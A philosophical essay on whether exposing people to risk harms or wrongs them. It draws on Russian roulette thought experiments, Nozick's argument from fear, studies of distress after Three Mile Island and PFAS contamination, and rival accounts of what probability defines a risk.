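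Contractualists usually set such limits by asking which rules people could reasonably reject. A careful driver can justify the risk he imposes because a ban on all driving would heavily burden almost everyone. A drunk driver can't, because a rule that allowed drunk driving would seriously endanger pedestrians to save some drivers the price of a taxi.

Maheshwari and Nyholm complain that Kumar never explains what is wrong with taking someone's life in your hands. He may not need to, because a careful driver also has the pedestrian's life in his hands. The drunk driver differs in that he has broken a rule the pedestrian is entitled to have him follow.

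Kumar's claim is about wronging. It would be a mistake to turn it into a claim about harm by saying that the driver takes away the pedestrian's standing, because he only ignores it, as someone might ignore a debt he still owes. If he could remove her standing, she would have no complaint left.

### The roulette player, the careless driver and the falling tree

The roulette player is easiest to condemn on Kumar's view, since her enjoyment couldn't justify gambling with the sleeper's life. Placani limits her argument in a way that excludes the standard case, where the player acts for the thrill. Like Martin, this player wants the danger and may be relieved when the gun doesn't fire. The argument could naturally be extended to her, since risking someone's life for a moment's fun seems to show about as much contempt as trying to kill them. But Placani would then have to say how much disregard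 for a person sets back that person's dignity, which she leaves open.

The domination account has a different problem with the roulette player. She acts at will, but not obviously with impunity, because she would probably go to prison if anyone found out. If she dominates the sleeper for a few moments because nobody is there to stop her, then every housemate of a heavy sleeper dominates that sleeper every night. If the threat of prison prevents the housemates from dominating the sleeper, we need to know why it doesn't also prevent the roulette player from doing so. Maheshwari and Nyholm often write of "domination-like effects", which may be meant to cover cases like this one, but the phrase is too vague to settle the matter.

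They also concede that domination doesn't obviously explain what is wrong with playing roulette on a baby or a dog, since Pettit meant his theory for relations between adults. They suggest that either a more general principle, such as one against disregarding others' serious interests, explains all the cases, or different risks are wrong for different reasons. Both replies are coherent, but a principle that protects the baby's serious interests would also protect an adult asleep in the next room. Domination would then be an additional complaint for her, and probably not her main one.

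Suppose a driver looks at his phone and drifts towards the pavement, narrowly missing a pedestrian who doesn't notice. He may well have put her in more danger than a single round of roulette would have, but he wasn't aiming at anyone and would have been horrified to hit her. If he insulted her at all, he insulted her much less than the roulette player insults the sleeper. Kumar can simply say that the driver broke the rule she was entitled to rely on.

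Domination doesn't distinguish the careless driver from a careful one, who has the same power to kill the pedestrian but uses it more carefully. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that their account implies ordinary driving, or even playing frisbee in the park, is wrong. They answer that any domination involved counts against these activities, but that the benefits often outweigh it. This may explain why we allow people to drive, but it doesn't explain what the careless driver did to the pedestrian that the careful one didn't.

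Nobody dominates or insults the person under the rotten branch, and nobody owes her a justification. That is the right answer if the question is who has wronged her. If she rents the house and her landlord ignores her letters about the tree, she has a complaint, and domination describes it well, especially if she can't afford to move and can't make him act. The philosopher Aaron James, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, thinks people have an interest in avoiding risks they can't control. But the tenant had no control over the branch even before her landlord heard about it. After he heard, the branch was no more likely to fall, but he could remove the danger and chose not to.

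The tree is a harder case for Placani, because she is giving an account of harm. Bowen finds it strange that the *risk* of a tree falling on him should harm him only when a person is responsible, since the tree itself would hurt him either way. He finds it equally strange that, on Placani's account, an attacker isn't harmed by the risk of being shot in justified self-defence, because the shooter doesn't disrespect him, although the bullet would harm him. Placani can fairly reply that some harms, such as slander, come only from people, and only when they act badly. But the harm is then the insult rather than the danger, so Stefánsson's woman with the heart condition, who was in danger for years, suffers no such harm.

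### Insult without danger, and danger without insult

Rowe's case of the gun that secretly holds a blank separates disrespect from danger more sharply. Beth aims at Adam, intending to kill him and not knowing that the gun can't hurt him. She acts as if his life were hers to take, just as she would with a live round, so the affront to his dignity can't depend on any real danger. In the reverse case, the actor who reasonably mistakes a real revolver for a replica exposes her colleague to a one-in-six chance of death without insulting her.

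Placani stipulates that the imposer must actually raise the chance of harm, so her account doesn't cover the case of the blank. But she gives no reason why an insult to Adam's dignity should require real danger. She could instead measure the risk by Beth's evidence, which gives Adam a one-in-six chance of death. Her account would then cover Beth's act, but the harm would still seem to come from what Beth was trying to do.

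An account based on domination gives a different answer, because it requires real power over someone's life. If the gun holds only a blank, Beth has no such power over Adam, whatever she believes, whereas with a live round she could keep pulling the trigger until it fired. The drawback is that Adam then has little or no complaint of domination about the blank, though most people would think he had almost as much reason to be outraged as if the round were live. Rowe's case doesn't undermine Kumar's view, which doesn't require the risk to have harmed Adam.

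Bowen raises a more basic objection, that Placani gets the order of explanation backwards. Pushing to the front of a queue is disrespectful only because the people in it are entitled to their places. Bowen thinks that exposing people to risk is likewise disrespectful only because we already owe them a duty not to do it. If so, disrespect can't explain why we have that duty.

Placani can answer that the relevant duty in her own cases is the ordinary duty not to kill. Trying to kill someone shows contempt for her life even if we have no separate duties about risk. This answer works for the daughter with the gun but not for the driver with the phone, whose disrespect, if he shows any, seems to consist of ignoring a duty to take care. Placani can also say that she infers the harm from the wrong and never meant the harm to explain it. Her claim that some risks harm people could then survive Bowen's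 objection, but the harm wouldn't be what makes imposing those risks wrong.

The other two accounts can avoid this circularity. Republicans can derive the duty from an ideal of people living together without masters, and Kumar can derive it from which rules people could reasonably reject. Pedestrians could certainly reject a rule that allowed drunk driving, but their most obvious reason is that it would get some of them killed. They could give that reason without supposing that a drunk driver harms the people he misses.

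## Fear, dread and anxiety caused by known risks

If a pedestrian sees the drunk driver coming and jumps clear, few people would deny that he harmed her. She was terrified, and she may sleep badly for weeks or start taking a longer way home. Hedonists count the terror as a harm because it is unpleasant. On the counterfactual account, he harmed her because she is worse off than she would have been if he had taken a taxi. Feinberg included emotional stability among the welfare interests, so on his account a bad enough fright harms her by setting back that interest.

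This agreement does little to support the view that pure risks are harmful, because fear requires awareness and the sleeper had none. Fear also doesn't require danger. A doctor could end the distress of Herington's Dina by telling her that her heart was healthy after all, but this wouldn't make her any safer. Ava would be safe but just as frightened if a surgeon secretly repaired her heart.

People usually fear the injury a risk might cause, just as they usually want safety in order to avoid injury. This counts against a possible reply that we fear exposure because exposure is bad for us, much as Nagel thought discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. A nervous flyer is relieved once the plane lands, but learning that a betrayal is over doesn't bring the same relief.

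### Nozick's argument from general fear

Fear can still give a society a reason to ban risky acts, including those that frighten nobody on a particular occasion. Robert Nozick argued along these lines in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her and asked why we don't let people cross it whenever they pay full compensation afterwards, meaning enough to leave her no worse off than if they hadn't crossed it.

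In Nozick's example, a man hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000, and thinks this was a good bargain. But if a stranger said he might break the man's arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it, the man would spend the month jumping at noises. Attackers could compensate their victims for fear as well as injury, but if the system permits assault for a fee, people fear assault in general rather than a particular attacker, so it is unclear why the attacker should pay for that fear. People who are afraid for years but never attacked would receive nothing. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting such acts. Compensation may be enough for other acts, such as taking someone's car for a while, because the owner wouldn't spend a month dreading it.

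He also considers paying victims immediately and bribing them to keep quiet about the attacks. This wouldn't work either, because people would still know that the system allowed attacks, and without any reports they couldn't estimate their own chances of being attacked.

The argument applies to Russian roulette. Under a rule that required only compensation for harm, a player whose gun doesn't fire would owe the sleeper nothing, unless exposure is itself a harm. Most people would be afraid in a town with that rule, so the town has good reason to ban the game, including the rounds that nobody ever learns about. But the sleeper is no more afraid than her neighbours, so this fear doesn't explain why she in particular has a complaint.

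Nozick admits that the argument fails if the duty to compensate would deter enough attacks to leave people unafraid. He also notes that people may not fear an injury if it is unlikely enough, even if they would dread it if it were certain. He is puzzled that people fear an attack even when they expect the injury and the compensation together to leave them better off. He answers that people fear parts of what would happen to them, such as the pain, whatever they think of the whole.

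Nozick's most damaging concession is that people who grew up among random attacks might learn to tolerate them, and then fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we prohibit them. A town that had grown used to roulette would no longer have this reason to ban it, but its sleepers would seem to have as strong a complaint as anyone else. Nozick's other reasons for prohibition would still apply, including that a system of paying for attacks uses people as means.

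### Distress after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No dangerous radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left their homes for around a week. The accident gave researchers an unusual chance to study fear of a danger that had done very little physical damage.

*Mediating influences of social support on stress at Three Mile Island* (Fleming, Baum and colleagues, 1982) compared people living near the damaged reactor with control groups more than a year after the accident. Those near the reactor showed more stress in their reported symptoms, their performance on tasks and the levels of catecholamines, a group of stress hormones, in their urine. But residents with more social support had fewer psychological and behavioural symptoms.

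Other comparisons were less clear. *Correlates of mental health in nuclear and coal-fired power plant workers* (1983) covered 104 workers at Three Mile Island, 122 at another nuclear plant and 151 at two coal-fired plants. The coal workers had somewhat more symptoms than the nuclear workers. *Effect of pregnancy during TMI crisis on mothers' mental health* compared women who were pregnant within ten miles of Three Mile Island during the accident with women from the same area who became pregnant afterwards. Five years after the accident, the two groups had similar mental health. Both groups lived near the plant, so this comparison can't reveal any distress they shared.

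*Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Nuclear Disasters* (Oe, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that followed people over time, 11 of them about Three Mile Island. Of the 24 studies that tracked changes on the same symptom scale, ten found no change, eight found improvement, two found that symptoms got worse, and four had mixed results. Some comparison groups in Pennsylvania also became more distressed, in one study because women's husbands had lost their jobs. The Three Mile Island accident clearly distressed many people, but it is hard to say how much of their later distress was fear of the reactor.

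### Distress about contaminated water

Studies of PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, can separate exposure from fear more directly because researchers can measure the chemicals in people's blood. In *Psychological distress in three Australian communities*, Lazarevic, Smurthwaite and colleagues surveyed 881 adults in places contaminated by firefighting foam and 801 in three comparison communities. After adjusting for other differences, they found that clinically significant anxiety was 2.82 times as common in the contaminated town of Katherine as in Alice Springs (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 6.89).

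Lazarevic and colleagues found little evidence that distress was more common among people with more of the chemicals in their blood, as would be expected if it depended on how much they had absorbed. In Katherine, each doubling of PFOS, one of the chemicals, was associated with 0.85 times as much anxiety, and the interval from 0.65 to 1.10 is compatible with no relationship. People worried about their health were more distressed, as were those who had worked with the foam or used bore water. The researchers think that perceived risk contributed to the distress and exposure did not. This is plausible, but they surveyed people only once, and the exposed participants came from a blood-testing programme, which may have attracted the most worried residents.

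Knowing about a risk can cause financial harm as well as fear. In ANU's *Living with PFAS 'forever chemicals' can be distressing*, one of the researchers mentions financial pressure from property losses.

Elinder, Erixson and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of an information shock on registry-based health indicators*, studied the Swedish town of Kallinge. On 16 December 2013, the municipality announced that the drinking water contained more than 100 times the guideline level of PFAS, and switched to a clean supply. The contamination had begun in the mid-1980s, so residents had drunk the water for decades without worrying about PFAS, and they learned of the danger on the day the contaminated supply ended.

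The researchers compared medical records for 3,093 adults in Kallinge with those for 36,863 adults nearby, before and after the announcement. They detected no increase in specialist visits or prescriptions over the next six months. Before the announcement, about 8.8% of the Kallinge group received medicines for conditions such as anxiety, insomnia or depression in a given quarter. Relative to the comparison group, that share fell by 0.2 percentage points in the first quarter afterwards and 0.4 in the second, both well within the margin of error.

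This suggests that the news didn't make large numbers of people seriously ill with worry, though they may still have been distressed. The national registers leave out primary care, and local reports described a health centre inundated with questions and a surge in bottled water sales. Elinder and colleagues suggest that a quick official response and high trust in Swedish authorities helped, so the same news might do more damage elsewhere.

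### What dread measures

"Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, described research on why some dangers alarm people more than others. People rated 81 hazards, from caffeine to nuclear reactor accidents, on characteristics such as how new and how controllable they were. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so researchers could summarise them with a few underlying dimensions. Hazards rank high on the dimension Slovic called "dread risk" when people find them dreadful, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and think their risks and benefits are unfairly distributed. A second dimension covers how new, unobservable and poorly understood a hazard seems.

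Dread strongly predicts which hazards the public considers risky and wants governments to regulate strictly. Experts' judgements follow expected annual deaths more closely. But a dread score describes how people view a hazard on average, and most of the raters may live nowhere near it. It doesn't measure how much distress anyone feels or how long it lasts, and someone can rate nuclear power as dreadful without being distressed by it.

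The dread score also includes judgements about control and fairness, so it doesn't measure fear alone. A resident who gives a nuclear plant a high score may be frightened, or she may resent running a risk for the benefit of customers in another city. The residents of Chandler seem to have objected to self-driving cars for a reason like the second. A high score therefore can't show that exposure is harmful, but dismissing it as ignorance of the death statistics would also be a mistake.

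### Who is responsible for the fear

Distress counts most clearly against the person who imposed a risk when the distress is reasonable and he had no good reason to create the danger. A drunk driver should expect to terrify people who see him, and he can't complain that they could have stayed calm.

Fear can be reasonable even when there is no danger. If a robber points a convincing replica gun at a cashier, he is fully to blame for her terror, since he set out to cause it. But the replica couldn't have hurt her, so she was harmed by the fear, not by a real risk of being shot.

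People who cause unreasonable fear don't necessarily wrong those who feel it. Suppose a man is ill with worry because he is convinced that his neighbour's wireless router will give him cancer. He may feel as bad as he would if he were right, but she doesn't wrong him by using it, although it would be kind of her to move it to another room. Nozick points out that lowering other people's wellbeing isn't enough to make an act a candidate for prohibition, because the act must first cross the boundary of someone's rights. We therefore need a view, independent of fear, about which risks people may impose. Fear can then add to the complaint against those who impose too much risk.

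Sometimes the person who gives a warning causes the fear. Nobody in Kallinge would have worried about the water that winter if officials had kept quiet, but the officials weren't to blame for the worry, because residents had good reason to want to know and whoever polluted the water made the warning necessary. An official who raised the alarm without checking the test results would be responsible for any fear that the facts didn't justify.

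Officials can also make justified fear worse. *Exploring Community Psychosocial Stress Related to Per- and Poly-Fluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Contamination* draws on nine interviews with residents and state health officials in American communities with contaminated water. Besides health worries and costs, interviewees described stress from institutions that dismissed people's concerns.

If distress were the only harm of exposure to risk, secrecy would seem better than it is. A firm that hid its pollution would harm nobody unless someone fell ill, and a whistleblower who revealed it would seem to have caused the harm.

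### Metropolitan Edison

A local association, People Against Nuclear Energy, sued over the planned restart of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had been out of service for refuelling during the accident. It argued that the restart would cause severe psychological distress, and its members described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to take evidence about this distress. An appeal court held that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions, obliged the Commission to consider it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

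The Court accepted that risk can cause enough stress to damage people's health, and all the parties agreed that the statute could cover effects on psychological health. But the Court held that the statute covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Warm water flowing into the river was such a change, but the risk of an accident was not, because a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". The restart would distress residents by creating a risk that they then perceived, and the Court thought this causal chain was too long. The Commission still had to consider what an accident would do if one happened, and it had done so.

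The Supreme Court also doubted that agencies could distinguish anxiety caused by the risk from anxiety caused by strong opposition to the decision. This is difficult, since Slovic's dread dimension also combines fear with objections about fairness and control. The difficulty is a reason to keep the inquiry out of environmental assessments, but it does not make the residents' suffering unimportant. Dougherty (1983), writing in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, thought the result hard to fault but found that the opinion left questions unresolved. Courts face a different question when someone seeks damages for fear of disease.

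The reactor restarted about six and a half years after the accident, so researchers could check the residents' prediction. *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart* followed local mothers of young children and found more symptoms afterwards, with relatively serious distress in a sizable group. Depression or anxiety after the original accident, earlier symptoms, and beliefs about personal risk all helped predict who would suffer. But Oe and colleagues describe a study that compared residents' physical complaints one month before and two months after the restart and found no increase in stress.

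Prince-Embury and Rooney (1995), in *Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island in 1985*, found that symptoms fell between 1985 and 1989 among residents who stayed, even though their fear of cancer increased. The most distressed residents may have moved away. The association was probably right that the restart would hurt some people, but the Commission would have struggled to predict how many or for how long.

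### Maheshwari's narrow range

Maheshwari's Contingent Claim is based on two harms that risk can cause, distress and burdensome precautions. She thinks it explains only a narrow range of wrongful risks. In one of her examples, Bill drives recklessly towards someone who is walking blindfolded. The walker feels no fear, but Bill still seems to wrong them.

Maheshwari also doubts that every frightened victim belongs in this range. Suppose Bill's driving gives you a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury, but you think the chance is one in two. She suggests that your exaggerated idea of the danger, rather than the risk itself, may cause your distress. But if Bill had driven carefully, you probably wouldn't have been frightened, so the real danger may still have been a necessary part of the cause. It can't matter that the danger affected you only through your beliefs, because that is true of all fear.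 Her doubt fits the robber's replica gun better, since the cashier would have been just as frightened whether or not the gun could fire.

Even if we count exaggerated fears, fear makes only a narrow range of risks harmful, because people have to notice a risk before it can frighten them. Fear also explains only part of what is wrong with the risks they do notice. The pedestrian who saw the drunk driver can complain that he frightened her, but she and a pedestrian who had her back to the road can both complain that he might have killed them.

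## Whose probability defines the risk

A pedestrian who complains that a drunk driver might have killed her is making a claim about probability. Some kinds of probability describe the world around her, while others describe what somebody believed about it or had reason to believe. Which kind she means matters little in a casual complaint, but a great deal if she claims that the risk itself left her worse off.

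In the usual roulette case, everyone puts the risk at one in six. This figure could be the shooter's own degree of belief that the gun will fire. People with different evidence or starting assumptions can hold different degrees of belief about the same event, and as Rowe notes, none of them has the "true" one. If the shooter's degree of belief sets the risk, a shooter who felt sure her luck would hold imposed almost no risk on the sleeper.

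We could instead ask what a reasonable person would believe on the available evidence. The shooter's faith in her luck then makes no difference, because a reasonable person who had watched her load the gun would put the chance at one in six.

A relative frequency doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. If people played many rounds of Russian roulette, the gun would fire in about a sixth of them. A physical chance doesn't depend on beliefs either, but it belongs to a single set-up. A radioactive atom may have a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour even if it is the last atom of its kind.

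Finally, one in six could be the judgement of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. The philosopher Richard Bradley has proposed this as a general account of objective probability, and Stefánsson uses it to argue that pure risks can harm people.

These probabilities differ when the shooter pulls the trigger, because the cylinder has already stopped. The probability that the gun will fire is still one in six based on her belief, her evidence, or the frequency across rounds of roulette. But the chamber under the hammer is empty, so the physical chance is zero, and anyone who could see inside the cylinder would also put the probability at zero.

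### One passenger, two frequencies

Finkelstein measured risk by relative frequency, which raises the question of which cases to count. Suppose that half of all people who fly in planes with Bill's engine fault die in a crash, and that 5% of people who fly on Thursdays die. One of Bill's passengers is flying on a Thursday, so she belongs to both groups, and both frequencies are correct. If she objects to a 50% risk of death but would accept 5%, Finkelstein's theory implies that whether Bill harmed her depends on which group we use, whereas whether a fall bruised her wouldn't depend on how we described the fall.

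The probability of a harm can change with how we describe the person or event, which philosophers call the reference class problem. In his Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book, Simons notes that a man's chance of dying in a car crash can change according to whether we class him as an American male, an actor born in Indiana or a regular smoker. Lawyers meet the same difficulty when they argue about what someone could have foreseen. If a railway employee pushes a passenger onto a train, an injury to a person far down the platform seems almost impossible. If we add that the passenger is carrying dynamite, the injury is easy to foresee.

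The Thursday figure seems misleading, since it is lower only because it mixes sound planes with defective ones. It seems sensible to count only cases that match this one in every respect that makes a difference. But that rule, applied strictly, may leave only this flight, which landed safely. The crack in Bill's engine had a specific length, the air was at a specific temperature, and the pilot throttled back at a specific moment. Perhaps engines with exactly that crack never fail under exactly those conditions.

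### Perry's argument from determinism

Perry rejected the idea that risk is a harm in a 1995 essay, "Risk, Harm, and Responsibility", and in 2003 he again based his objection on what he called risk's "peculiar epistemic character". The argument is easiest to follow if we assume determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later.

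If determinism is true, a complete description of the flight puts the passenger in a group whose members all die or all survive. The harm in the first group is death, and nobody in the second was going to die. We get a figure in between, such as 50%, only by leaving out relevant facts, usually because we don't know them. The figure therefore partly reflects our ignorance, and it is hard to see how a passenger's life could go worse because other people are ignorant about an engine. Parr and Slavny raise a similar Determinism Objection against the views that pure risks are harms and that they impede autonomy.

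A defender could answer that relative facts can still matter. A man may be rich by the standards of his village and poor by those of the capital, and his position in the village affects him because he lives there. But it is harder to say why the passenger's membership of the defective-plane group should affect how well her life goes. The group matters to someone advising her before take-off, who doesn't yet know whether she will survive, but that reason for choosing it no longer applies once the plane has landed.

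Determinism may be false. If the engine's survival depended on the decay of an atom, there might be no further facts that could change the 50% figure, and Perry's argument would not apply. But it would be strange if the sleeper's harm depended on this. Suppose one shooter uses an ordinary revolver, while another uses a gun triggered by radioactive decay, with a one-in-six chance of firing. Neither gun goes off. If only physical chances can harm people, the second shooter's target may have suffered a harm that the first shooter's target escaped, yet hardly anyone would think the second target was worse off.

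Even if Perry is right about harm, people might still be liable for imposing risks. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend McCarthy's theory of such liability against criticisms by Perry and Ripstein.

### Rowe's gun and lottery machine

Rowe argues separately against the subjective and objective versions of the Risk Harm Thesis. To challenge the subjective version, he uses a case in which Beth doesn't know that the gun holds a blank. If it had gone off, she would have believed she had shot Adam, but he would have been uninjured.

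He concludes from this that a risk of harm can't, in itself, interfere with someone's interests and so set them back. He calls this the Interference Objection. Beth's degree of belief exists only in her mind, while Adam sits safely on his bench. Stefánsson mentions a possible exception, since Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him, and her love would also exist only in her mind. This seems right, but Adam's interest in being loved is an interest in Beth's state of mind, unlike his interest in not being shot.

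This is slightly unfair to Oberdiek's account, because a reasonable person's evidence can exist outside anyone's head. Beth may have thought her gun was dangerous because a shop assistant had put blanks in a box labelled as live ammunition. But if the assistant had labelled the box correctly, Beth would have had no reason to think so, and Adam would have been just as safe. The wrong label may have made Beth's act look more dangerous, but it didn't make Adam any worse off.

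Rowe's example for objective risk is a machine he calls Deadly Bingo. Twenty numbered balls tumble in a container, and a loaded gun aimed at Adam fires immediately if number 13 comes out. Beth switches the machine on, another ball comes out, and Adam never learns of the danger. Rowe asks when the risk began to harm Adam, if it did.

Rowe argues that the risk can't have harmed Adam when Beth built the machine, because there was no risk until she switched it on. It can't have harmed him when the ball came out either, because by then the draw had settled whether the gun would fire. That leaves the time when the balls were tumbling. Rowe tests this possibility by imagining a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work and foresees that number 13 will not come out. A guardian who knew of the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to remove the risk. But if the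 risk were itself a harm, it would be rational to want it gone, other things being equal, as it would be for a headache.

Someone might object that real people can't make such predictions, and that the risk is harmful because our knowledge is imperfect. Rowe replies that this objection relies on subjective risk, which he has already rejected.

The question about timing is a weak objection on its own, because it is not odd for a harm to last as long as some balls are tumbling. The argument therefore depends on the predictor. It also depends on Rowe's assumption, which his opponents share, that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world. If they could not, there would have been no chance of Adam being shot, and the guardian's refusal to pay would prove nothing.

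People who value safety for its own sake will say that the guardian should pay a little, much as they will reject Herington's claim that Bao was no worse off than Carol. But they can't easily say what the money would buy, because it wouldn't change what happens to Adam or, given the causes already at work, protect him from anything.

### Stefánsson's reply and its cost

Stefánsson accepts that Rowe's objections work well in a deterministic world if risks are beliefs or frequencies. He thinks they fail if risks are instead the probabilities that Bradley's ideal reasoner would assign. No such reasoner has to exist, so the probability may not be in anyone's mind. It depends entirely on facts about the world, as temperature does. A hot day can make running unsafe for someone, and Stefánsson thinks a risk of heart attack can set back her interest in safety in much the same way, even if she doesn't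 know about it.

The comparison shows that risk can be as objective as temperature, but it doesn't show that risk can harm. Heat harms a runner if it gives her heatstroke. If she stays at home or finishes her run in good health, the heat has at most made running unsafe, and the dispute is about whether a loss of safety is itself a harm.

Stefánsson says that in Deadly Bingo, Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the button, provided that this creates some objective probability of number 13 coming out. He doesn't think a perfect predictor undermines this view. If someone can predict with certainty that the gun won't fire, then the best possible judgement is that the probability of its firing is zero. Adam then faces no objective risk, so Rowe hasn't described a harmless risk.

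This answers Rowe's example, but if perfect prediction is always possible, the ideal reasoner will assign a probability of zero to every injury that doesn't happen. There would then be no pure risks, and so none that harm anyone. Stefánsson claims that his defence works whether or not determinism is true, so it requires limits on what even an ideal reasoner could know.

Suppose a builder lays floor tiles that give off a poisonous dust, decades before anyone can detect it. One in a hundred people who live with the tiles falls ill. A tenant lives with them for a year and stays healthy. If the ideal reasoner can use only the instruments of the time, the tenant was at no risk until someone invented a detector. This can't be right, since scientists who discovered the dust would tell her that she had been in danger all along. If the reasoner can instead know everything that the laws of nature and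 the state of the world imply, and determinism is true, the reasoner knew from the start that she would stay well.

A position between these extremes may be possible, in which the reasoner can know about the dust but no possible instrument could measure the tenant's body, or twenty tumbling balls, precisely enough to foresee the result. Illness and a shot could then each have a small probability even in a deterministic world. But roulette would still be a problem for Stefánsson, because once the cylinder has stopped, an ordinary X-ray would show that the chamber under the hammer is empty. At most, then, the sleeper was at risk while the cylinder was spinning, and the shooter could have spun it in the kitchen before she went upstairs.

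Stefánsson suggests in a note that "Humean" chances would also meet Rowe's objections. These are, roughly, the probabilities that best summarise the overall pattern of events in the world. They can lie between zero and one even if determinism is true, so the one-in-twenty chance in Deadly Bingo would remain. But it could remain even given a perfect prediction that number 13 would not come out. Stefánsson could then no longer reply that the predictor removes the risk, and he would have to explain why the guardian should pay to remove it.

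### Oberdiek on describing a risk

Oberdiek's view makes more sense as an account of what people owe each other when they act under uncertainty. According to Simons, he finds purely subjective accounts "suitably practical but insufficiently normative", because they don't allow us to fault someone who ignores strong evidence and sincerely believes that she is being safe. Purely objective accounts do allow this, but they are impractical because they don't specify which of the countless frequencies she should act on.

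Oberdiek's solution is to treat the choice of description as partly a moral matter. We owe it to others to describe the risks we impose on them in a way that we could justify to them. This includes taking reasonable care to find out the facts before acting, but it doesn't require us to know everything. Oberdiek rejects Thomson's view that a person's duty depends on the actual facts, including those that come to light only afterwards. Thomson's view makes it difficult to say what duty the roulette player broke, since the chamber was in fact empty.

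Oberdiek adds that we should give a risk its "gravest characterization", so that people who impose risks can't play them down. For example, a mine owner should consider the danger to coal miners in West Virginia, not the smaller danger to everyone who lives in coal country. Bill would likewise have to use the figure for defective planes, not the one for Thursdays.

Simons agrees about the miners but asks how far to narrow the group. Inattentive miners face a graver risk than miners in general, and so do those who are already ill or choose not to use safety equipment. He also doubts that we can always separate the people who impose risks from the people who bear them, since most drivers do both. If everyone runs similar risks and shares the benefits, it may be too strict to always insist on the gravest description.

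Burri (2022) goes further, arguing that principles about permissible risks should not refer to quantified individual risks at all, because any estimate a person could use will probably not fit her situation. This is plausible for a driver or someone walking a dog, who can take care without knowing any odds. It is also plausible for unprecedented dangers, such as those people fear from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to count. It is less convincing for a doctor choosing between two drugs with good data on both.

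Placani combines frequencies with shared values. The frequencies determine whether an act makes harm more likely, but communities differ in which increases they regard as significant, and some may not see an activity as risky. These differences could well affect whether someone acts wrongly. For example, drivers on a mountain road may owe each other less caution where everyone expects to drive fast. It would be stranger if the differences also affected whether someone is harmed, so that a pedestrian suffered a harm on one side of a border but not on the other because people on the first side worry more about cars.

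None of this answers Rowe's objection that one person's evidence can't set back another person's interests. But the objection doesn't need an answer if the claim is only that Beth wronged Adam, since it makes sense to judge her by what she had reason to believe.

### Smith on abnormal outcomes

Smith accepts probability as a legitimate measure of risk, but he thinks there is another, which he calls normic risk. It depends on how abnormal it would be for an action to lead to harm. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the action itself. An improbable outcome can therefore be normal. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely unlikely, but it needs no special explanation when it comes up.

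Smith treats the possible outcomes of an action as possible worlds and ranks them by how normal they are. If someone is harmed in any of the most normal worlds, the normic risk is at its maximum. Otherwise, the risk is lower the further down the ranking the first harmful world is. Adding revolvers to a game of Russian roulette lowers the probabilistic risk but leaves the normic risk at its maximum. Smith thinks this explains our mixed feelings about the game when the chance of being shot is small.

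He also applies the idea to an example from McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom would have a one-in-a-million chance. If we have rights only against risks above some threshold between those two probabilities, using the river infringes nobody's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, using the river has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming at least one person.

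Spreading a normic risk over many people doesn't reduce it. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to be poisoned, there must be some particular person whose poisoning would be normal. In the ordinary version of the story, using the river infringes a million people's rights and using the pond infringes one person's. But suppose high fences and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river. A poisoning would then need a special explanation, such as why the victim climbed the fence. Smith allows that the pond could then be the worse choice even if all the probabilities stayed the same, though he admits that some people will balk at this.

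Normic risk, which Smith offers as a basis for rights, would be much less plausible as a measure of harm. It would imply that the sleeper is just as badly off with one bullet among a hundred thousand revolvers as with a single loaded gun. Smith's tentative explanation of why normalcy matters also concerns the person who acts. If a toaster causes a fatal fire, the person who made toast is less responsible because something else also went wrong, whereas a roulette player would be fully responsible for a death at any odds.

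Smith notes that a version of the reference class problem remains, because the size of a risk can depend on how much we include in the description of an action. If we say that Beth "fires a gun she has just loaded", it would be normal for Adam to die, but if we say that she "fires a gun that holds a blank", his death would be very hard to explain.

Beth wrongs Adam when she fires the blank, although he is in no danger, whereas the builder's tiles endanger the tenant through no wrong on the builder's part. A probability based on a reasonable person's evidence lets us judge correctly whether each of them wronged someone. But anyone who thinks that exposure is itself a harm needs a probability that describes the victim's situation. In the roulette case, we may mistake the one-in-six figure, which comes from the shooter's evidence, for a fact about the sleeper.

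| Conception of risk | Risk from the blank | Risk from the empty chamber, as the shooter pulls the trigger | Risk from the undetectable dust | Can this risk be a harm? | Can it explain a wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imposer's belief | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | None | No, because it exists only in the imposer's mind | Partly, but it excuses people who ignore the evidence |
| A reasonable person's evidence | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | None | No, because the evidence can change while the victim's position stays the same | Yes |
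| Relative frequency | 1 in 6 among rounds of roulette, none among blanks | 1 in 6 among rounds of roulette, none among empty chambers | 1 in 100 among people living with the tiles | Only if something about the victim picks out the group | Only if the imposer should have known the frequency |
| Physical chance | None | None | Perhaps 1 in 100, but none if her good health was already settled | Possibly, but not in ordinary roulette | Not in the case of the blank |
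| An ideal reasoner's judgement | None | None, if the reasoner can know where the bullet is | Some, unless the reasoner could also foresee that she would stay well | Possibly, if even the best predictions are imperfect | Not in the case of the blank |
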